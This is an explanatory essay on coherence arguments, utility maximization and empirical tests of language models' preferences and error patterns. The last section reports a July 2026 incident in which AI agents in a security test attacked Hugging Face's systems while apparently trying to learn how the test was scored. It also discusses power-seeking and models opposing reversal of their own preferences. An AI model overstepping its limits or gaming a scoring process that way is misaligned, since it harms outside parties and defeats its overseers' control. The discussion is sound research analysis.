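*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's point technically sound but says that it overlooks a link between coherence and goals. One such link is that a coherent agent's goals can be much shorter to describe than its behaviour. For example, a ranking of 1,000 outcomes settles 499,500 choices between pairs of them. The function that fits the twitching robot has to record every twitch, so it is no shorter than the behaviour. A utility function helps an observer predict an agent only if it is much shorter than a record of what the agent does, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not guarantee that.

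Katja Grace, who founded the research project AI Impacts, argues against Shah that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards pursuing goals, even if they do not prove that any agent will end up doing so (*Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, 2021). AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts Shah's point that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, and reaches the same conclusion about a pressure. The strength of that pressure depends on how much an agent loses by being inconsistent.

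### What the theorems prove

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) disputes an earlier step, the claim that certain theorems show an agent must either be describable as an expected-utility maximizer or risk following a dominated strategy. *There are no coherence theorems* examines the theorems that writers on AI safety cite for this claim and finds that none proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about losses. Dutch book arguments do show that an agent with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they put no limits on its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent can rank all its options.

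Thornley doubts this assumption, which philosophers call completeness. Suppose someone can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent between them, adding one dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still prefers neither with the dollar added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Simon's person weighing a salary against a pleasant climate may well have such a gap.

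A gap in an agent's preferences can expose it to a money pump. The owner of the egg swaps it for the album, which she does not consider worse. She then swaps the album for the egg minus one dollar, which she does not consider worse than the album. She is now plainly worse off, with the same egg and one dollar less.

But her preferences don't require her to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that such an agent never accept an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, once the owner has traded the egg for the album, she refuses to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar.

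If she knows which offers are coming and plans ahead, the policy never makes her act against her preferences. She gives up an option A only if she can still reach some option C that is not worse than A. Suppose the policy later forbade an option B because B is worse than A, and left her with C although she preferred B. Then C would be worse than B and B worse than A, so C would be worse than A, which contradicts her reason for giving up A.

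Shah, in the discussion below Thornley's post, answered with a small theorem of his own. Let P(x, y) be the amount that an agent would pay to move from situation x to situation y. If no series of moves can bring the agent back to its starting point having paid more than it received, then

P(x, y) > 0 and P(y, z) > 0 imply P(z, x) < 0

If P(z, x) were zero or more, the agent could go from x to y to z and back to x and lose money. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles and doesn't show that the agent maximizes expected utility. The theorem also assumes that the agent can put a price on every move, and therefore assumes completeness. By the end, the two agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake or merely left an assumption unstated.

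Thornley's policy is hard for a limited agent to follow, because the agent has to remember every option it has turned down and foresee the offers it will get. Thornley says that if an agent loses money because it cannot do this, its preferences are not to blame. That is a fair point about rationality, but losing money still puts pressure on the agent to change.

An outsider may also be unable to tell such an agent from one with complete preferences. The owner who ends up with the album has acted as if she ranks it above the egg, but on another occasion she might keep the egg, which would fit the opposite ranking. So a description of the agent as a maximizer could fit all its past choices and still be useless for predicting later ones.

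### What does it cost to be exploitable?

The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2023 that even an agent with provably exploitable preferences may have little reason to change them. To run a money pump, somebody has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them, and be able to make the right offers. The agent also has to keep paying, and most people would refuse to continue after the first circle of trades. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, likewise notes that an agent that others could exploit in theory may lose little in practice.

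Bales also points out that coherent preferences protect an agent from very little exploitation. Fraudsters rely on false information, employers on economic power, and professional investors on knowing more than their customers. KataGo, for example, has a consistent goal, which is to win, but opponents have beaten it by exploiting errors in its estimates.

Successful organizations can have circular preferences too. Bales gives the example of a company board that decides by majority vote:

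| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

A three-member board that decides by majority vote can have circular preferences if two members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Many companies decide this way despite fierce competition, so either these cycles seldom do much harm or voting has benefits that make up for it. The comparison with an artificial agent is loose, since a chairman can stop a board from voting on the same thing repeatedly. But it suggests that some inconsistencies may survive competition for a long time, and it is relevant to any AI system that has to combine the wishes of many people.

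One of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions is that, for any three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. An agent violates this condition if it would pay a penny to avoid any risk of the worst option, whether the risk is 10% or one in a billion. Such an agent may spend money unwisely, but nobody has shown that a money pump can lead it into a certain loss.

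### The price of full coherence

Simon's objection to economic man applies to coherence as well, because a limited agent may be unable to afford it. Consider an agent with beliefs about 300 yes-or-no facts. To be ready for any question about how they are connected, it could store the probability of every combination in a table with

2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰

entries, which is more than the number of bits that, by Lloyd's estimate, all the matter and radiation in the universe could store.

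An agent can avoid the table if the facts have some structure. If each fact depends directly on at most three others, a Bayesian network can describe the whole set with 300 × 2³ = 2,400 numbers. But the agent must still calculate the probabilities it needs from those numbers, and exact calculation is NP-hard in general.

Even checking whether an agent's beliefs are consistent is computationally hard. If an agent is certain that each clause of a logical formula is true, its beliefs are coherent only if some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables makes all the clauses true together. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard.

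Preferences are much easier to keep consistent if it doesn't matter what they are. An agent that values everything at its market price can never have circular preferences, but it ignores whatever the price leaves out. Staying coherent while also responding correctly to new evidence takes far more work, and capable agents would need to do both.

Becoming coherent also carries risks for the agent. *AI prediction case study 5* argues that the theorem Omohundro relies on does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximizer. An agent that writes down a utility function may leave out something it cares about, as Dantzig's fullness score left out taste, and will then sacrifice that thing for any small gain elsewhere. An agent that does not fully understand its own values might reasonably decide not to write down a utility function. The paper cites Simon (1955) for the view that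 bounded rationality is the best an agent can achieve, so the benefits of coherence will always be partial.

Bales adds a difficulty for an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and removes the cycle by building a successor that prefers A to C. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which leaves it worse off by the designer's own preferences.

### Coherence where it pays

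Capable agents need not be wildly inconsistent, even though full coherence takes a lot of computation and money pumps are rare. Bales thinks a weaker form of the argument that they will behave like maximizers still holds. An agent can describe the world more coarsely, since 20 yes-or-no facts need only about a million entries in a probability table. It can also approximate the right probabilities, or be coherent only in situations that it meets often or where others are likely to exploit it. An AI will interact with people often, so it might behave like a maximizer in most of those interactions and be inconsistent elsewhere.

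A prediction in the spirit of resource-rational analysis is that an agent will repair an inconsistency only when the repair is worth the computation. If a circle of preferences costs the agent $60 a year and finding it takes $1,000 worth of computing, the agent should leave it alone. If the agent makes the same kind of trade a million times a day, it should repair the circle at once. Cheaper computation makes more repairs worthwhile, but never all of them, because the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of things the agent has beliefs about.

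The weaker form has the same gap as Friedman's defence of economic man. Like the firm that bought two small projects instead of one large one, an agent can come within 1% of the highest expected utility and behave very differently from a maximizer. Whether this matters for predicting power-seeking depends on how much the agent would gain from power. If controlling more resources would add half a percent to its expected utility, an agent that comes within 1% of the maximum may or may not seek them. If it would double its expected utility, an agent that left them alone would fall far short of the maximum. Omohundro's argument that more resources usually help does not establish which case is typical, and the risk of failure makes trying less worthwhile.

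### What the three descriptions predict

The descriptions of an agent as a maximizer, a satisficer or a heuristic searcher lead to different expectations:

| | Maximizer | Satisficer | Heuristic searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | Whenever it raises expected utility, even slightly | If the first acceptable plan happens to involve it | If its rules or estimates lead it to examine such plans |
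| Meeting an obstacle | Takes the best remaining route, however unusual | Searches further, or lowers its standard | Tries routes like those that worked before |
| Errors in unfamiliar situations | Pursues a badly specified goal competently | Accepts something that only looks good enough | Misjudges options, sometimes badly |
| More computation | Comes closer to the best result, and to the worst flaws in its goal | Reaches its standard sooner, and may raise it | Improves steadily but keeps blind spots in its estimates |

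An agent that satisfices may still seek power. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers satisficers as well as maximizers, so for most goals either kind of agent would tend to keep its options open. A heuristic searcher differs mainly in which strategies it can find, as the two algorithms that played Montezuma's Revenge did, so the absence of power-seeking in a weak system is poor evidence that a stronger one won't seek power.

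New obstacles distinguish a heuristic searcher from a maximizer more clearly. A heuristic searcher that met many blocked roads in training will have learned to go around them, so it will look like a maximizer. If its usual route is blocked in a way its training never covered, it may repeat itself or give up, whereas a maximizer would find whatever route remains, including one its designers never thought of and would not have allowed.

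Maximizers and heuristic searchers call for different precautions. If an agent is close to a maximizer, most of the danger lies in its goal, and its behaviour in unfamiliar situations will be purposeful and hard to stop. If it is a heuristic searcher, people should also expect failures that serve no goal, as when KataGo gives away two stones and gains nothing in return. Such failures can still do a lot of damage if the agent controls something important.

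More computation brings an agent closer to a maximizer if it settles for good enough options because its search is limited, but changes it much less if its goal is only to reach a good enough outcome. For an agent that searches using heuristics, the effect of more computation depends on how good its estimates are. For example, longer searches corrected most of Leela's endgame mistakes but did not help MuZero at Atari.

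### Goals, methods and outcomes

The three descriptions conflict much less than they appear to, because one describes an agent's goal, another its method, and the third its outcomes. The goal determines which results the agent prefers, and whether it still prefers more above some threshold. The method determines which options it examines and when it stops. The outcomes may be close to the best possible, or merely so good that people cannot see how to improve on them.

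AlphaZero has a maximizer's goal, since a win always counts for more than a draw. It finds its moves by heuristic search and plays far better than any person, but not perfectly. Simon's house seller also has a maximizer's goal, because she would rather have more money, but she takes the first offer that meets her price. AlphaZero can therefore be called a maximizer for its goal and a heuristic searcher for its method.

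Disagreement remains over whether a capable agent would place value on results above a threshold, and whether it would stop at the first acceptable option or keep looking. The coherence argument bears mainly on outcomes. It gives some reason to expect that capable agents will not waste resources in easily noticed ways, but little indication of which goals they will have or how they will search. To predict whether an agent will try to take control of a power station, one needs to know whether control would serve its goal, whether its search would find such a plan, and whether it would stop at a safer plan first.

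## What do tests of current AI models show?

Two studies of language models seem to disagree about whether capable systems behave like maximizers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that larger models answer questions about their preferences more consistently, as the coherence arguments would suggest. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that models' mistakes become more haphazard the longer they think and act.

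### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues put together 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so a program picked the pairs that were likely to be most informative. They put each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

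They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the answers. Each outcome x gets an average utility μₓ and a spread σₓ, which allows for answers that vary from one attempt to the next. The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the chance that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below z. If both spreads are 1 and x is ahead by 1, the model should choose x 76% of the time. If x is ahead by 3, it should do so 98% of the time. No set of averages can reproduce preferences that run in circles, so a good fit is a sign of coherence.

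The accuracy of the fit rose steadily with model size. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* on seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, with outcomes such as policy proposals and numbers of lives saved. Their fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

Mazeika and colleagues also counted circles directly in randomly drawn sets of three outcomes. Choosing at random within each pair would produce a circle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. But 500 outcomes contain about 20.7 million such sets, so even a rate of half a percent would leave about 100,000 circles for someone like Gustafsson's dean to look for.

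Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the values they gave its outcomes. This held even when the question gave no probabilities and the models had to estimate them, as with the result of a future election.

To test whether models act on these utilities, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. They checked whether the model named the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models did so more than 60% of the time. A perfect maximizer would always do so, although some misses may come from near ties or errors in the fitted utilities.

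Models moderately favoured outcomes that would give an AI power without coercion, but this preference did not grow with model size. Larger models were more opposed to coercive power and to futures in which their own preferences were reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say their opposition to such reversals does not show that present models actively resist them.

One of their findings counts against coherence. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and various sums later, and larger models came closer to what economists call hyperbolic discounting, in which a sum n months away is worth

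amount / (1 + k·n)

with k measuring impatience. Suppose that k is 0.2. The model then prefers $1,000 now to $1,150 next month, which is worth only $958 to it. If both payments are a year further off, they are worth $294 and $319, so it prefers the $1,150. If it kept to the same formula, it would change its mind when the year was up, and somebody could charge it for the change. The researchers only offered choices between now and later, so this reversal follows from the curve and not from choices that they observed. But it is a kind of inconsistency that seems to grow with capability.

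### Does the order of the options matter?

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose the money when the researchers raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that always answering "A" is how the model expresses indifference when it has to choose. They therefore average over both orders, which counts such answers as a 50–50 preference and makes the utilities fit much better.

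In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) count the same habit as incoherence, arguing that the source of circular choices should not matter. Averaging shows what a model prefers without the effect of order, but every real offer comes in some order. A trader who controlled the order could probably get GPT-4o to sell the car for $3,000 and then buy it back for slightly more.

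Other changes of presentation made little difference in Mazeika and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o and its smaller version. The fitted utilities stayed strongly correlated when they translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question, relabelled the options or placed the questions inside long software logs.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether the results of surveys of language models' cultural values describe the model or merely reflect the survey's design. They concluded that such surveys have serious limitations, because a model's stated values can shift with how a question is asked.

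These results may be compatible. A model will rank an asteroid strike below a kayak under almost any wording, and a list with many such easy comparisons will produce strong correlations. Cultural surveys ask about attitudes on which a model may have only a slight leaning, so the wording can change the answer. If so, a fitted utility function predicts a model's choices well when the outcomes are very different but poorly when the choice is close.

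Numerical valuations are harder to keep consistent than choices. Someone who values a lamp at €50 and a clock at €30 should be willing to pay up to €20 to exchange the clock for the lamp. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models for judgments of this sort about a person's preferences, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. These were estimates of somebody else's values, so they are weak evidence of the models' own preferences. But an AI agent that shops or negotiates for a person might rely on such estimates.

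### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the fitted utilities motivate models. They asked models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their text won a competition. One version of the prompt named an outcome that the model ranked high, and the other named one that it ranked low. A panel of three AI judges compared the two texts without seeing the prompts.

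The researchers also changed other parts of the prompt, to check that models could write better and that the judges would notice.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the text from the first prompt won |
|---|---|
| Success funds an outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| The prompt demands great effort, or does not | 76.8% |
| The prompt calls the model "world-class", or "skilled" | 61.2% |
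| Success funds a harmful cause, or nothing in particular | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes is indistinguishable from chance. The models wrote no better even with the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake.

The models may not have believed in the sponsor. They did read that part of the prompt, since they wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, but training against harmful requests could explain this without any belief about consequences. Still, the experiment shows that the models could have written better but did not do so to get what they had said they wanted. At least in these tasks, they were not maximizing the utility function that predicted their choices. The researchers left out the most capable models because of the cost.

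Wang and colleagues had models start on whatever they picked, which gave their choices more direct consequences. They gave 20 models three kinds of choice: between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, between two questions to answer, and between two pieces of professional work. On the questions, more capable models had fewer circular preferences. Leaving out models that strongly favoured the option in one position weakened this trend somewhat, and made the corresponding trend on professional work indistinguishable from chance.

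The models preferred some tasks to others. They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. Developers have no obvious reason to train for this preference, since customers want AI to do tedious work.

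A model that dislikes sorting words has a preference about its own next action, like Shah's twitching robot. Even if that preference is very consistent, it is little evidence about whether the model seeks power.

### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues gave models the same tasks many times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. A model that pursued the wrong goal in the same way every time would have only bias. The researchers' main measure, which they call error-incoherence, is the share of the error that is due to variance, with both added up over all the questions:

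variance share = Σ variance / Σ error

The table uses one of the researchers' versions of the measure, which adds up the squared differences between the model's answer and the correct one. Suppose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and a model answers A nine times out of ten and B otherwise. Its average answer is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, so its squared bias is (1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.02.

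| Answers in 100 attempts | Bias² | Variance | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A 10 times, B 90 times | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| A 50 times, B 50 times | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A 90 times, B 10 times | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

A high variance share means that when a model fails, another attempt would probably turn out differently. It does not mean that the model fails often, since the best model in the table has the highest share.

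The researchers collected at least 30 attempts per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included difficult science questions, real software problems and questions about AI safety. In one extreme case, Sonnet 4's answer to a question about being disconnected changed on nearly every attempt.

The variance share rose with the length of the model's reasoning in every kind of task. Questions that need long reasoning also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had a much higher variance share than the shorter half, although accuracy was about the same. This does not prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may also write more after its reasoning goes wrong. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved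 and the variance share fell slightly for every model but Sonnet 4.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their variance share also fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it tended to rise, though the trend was noisy. Part of that rise may be an arithmetic result of better accuracy. A small model that nearly always gives the same wrong answer to a hard question has a low variance share, while a larger model that gets it right half the time has a higher one, as the table shows.

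When the researchers averaged E answers from o4-mini, the variance (the scatter between answers) fell in proportion to 1/E, while the bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world often can't average several attempts, because actions such as deleting a file can't be undone.

### A network trained to imitate an optimizer

The researchers also built an artificial case in which they knew the goal exactly. They wrote a program that walks down to the lowest point of the function

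f(x) = ½ (x − b)ᵀ A (x − b)

where x is a position described by four numbers, b is the lowest point, and A sets how steeply the ground rises in each direction. They chose A so that the ground curves 50 times as sharply in one direction as in another, like a long, narrow valley. The program takes steps of a fixed length in the steepest direction downhill.

They then trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, on 20,000 of these walks. Each network learned to predict the program's next step from its current position, as a language model predicts the next word. Afterwards it had to take 2,048 steps by itself from new starting points, starting each step where its previous one had ended.

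Larger networks followed the correct path for longer and ended closer to the lowest point. Their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so most of the error that remained in the largest networks was variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the goal before they learned to reach it reliably.

The setting favours this result in some ways. Training rewarded each network only for copying single steps, not for reaching the bottom, so it had little practice in recovering from its own mistakes. AlphaZero's training, by contrast, rewarded it for winning games. In the test, the networks also always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so all the variance came from the different starting points.

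### Inconsistent errors and consistent goals

Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents and is less likely to consistently pursue a wrong goal. This prediction goes further than their measurements, because an agent can act inconsistently while pursuing the same goal. A burglar who tries a different window every night still has the same aim, and Leela's endgame mistakes did not mean that it had stopped trying to win. A consistent error also doesn't have to come from a goal. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is biased but probably isn't trying to mislead anyone.

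The tasks were also poorly suited to revealing wrong goals, because the researchers believe the training objectives were close to what the developers intended. They divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people wanted. Where developers have specified the objective badly, they worry that the second part would dominate the errors of very capable models, because the other sources of error shrink. They therefore want more research on badly specified goals, even though their results suggest that haphazard failures will be common.

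They also argue that we should expect incoherence in general because, among all systems that change over time, those that optimize a fixed objective are extremely rare. They are right about the rarity, but systems that play Go at a superhuman level are also extremely rare, and training has produced them. Training does not pick systems at random, so the rarity of a kind of system is weak evidence about how often training will produce it.

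A simple model shows how much depends on whether an agent has any consistent pull in a wrong direction. Suppose that at every step an agent drifts off course by a fixed amount d and also by a random amount of typical size s. After n steps

bias² = n² · d² and variance = n · s²

If the steady drift per step, d, is a tenth of the random error per step, s, nearly all of the error after one step is variance. After 100 steps bias and variance are equal, and after 10,000 steps 99% of the error is bias. Real tasks are more complicated, because an early mistake can change everything that follows. But in this model, the rising variance share that Hägele and colleagues found cannot come from a steady drift. A small but steady wrong goal would become easier to see as tasks grew longer.

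### How both results can hold

Mazeika's group and Hägele's group measured different things, so both can be right. A model can choose between two described outcomes by answering with a single letter, so errors have almost no chance to build up. Solving a software problem takes many steps, and an error at any step can change the result.

Mazeika and colleagues average repeated answers and test whether the averages are consistent, while Hägele and colleagues measure how far single attempts scatter around the average. In the fitted utility model, an agent whose average preferences are perfectly consistent still picks the less valued of two outcomes 24% of the time when their mean utilities differ by 1 and each has a standard deviation of 1. A model can therefore have coherent preferences on average and still behave inconsistently from one attempt to the next.

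These results fit the distinction between an agent's goal and its method. The choice experiments concern the goal, and they show that models rank outcomes fairly consistently when asked. The error measurements mostly concern the method. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment concerns the connection between goal and method, which was missing in the models they tested.

### Longer tasks in 2026

Recent results on long tasks include examples of both patterns. Epoch AI's FrontierMath results on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős show that models solve more of them when they have a larger search budget. This is what one would expect of a heuristic searcher whose failures vary. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success and somebody can check the answers, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

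1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a single attempt will probably fail, but at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 63% of the time, and at least one of 500 will succeed 99% of the time. If a model always made the same mistake, its chance of success would be zero and more attempts would not help. Inconsistency is therefore much less of a handicap where answers are easy to check and failed attempts do little harm.

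An incident in July 2026 looks more like the consistent pursuit of an unintended aim. During a security test, OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, and that they persisted. Under Hägele and colleagues' measure, this behaviour would count as bias if the agents did the same in repeated runs. It also resembles the case these researchers worry about, in which the training objective differs from what people wanted.

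This incident shows that an agent can keep pursuing an aim nobody gave it through a long series of steps, even though agents of its kind often fail haphazardly at ordinary work. It doesn't show how often agents behave this way, especially since people investigated it because it was serious. The behavior also doesn't require a utility function over the whole world, because a learned habit of trying to score well might be enough.
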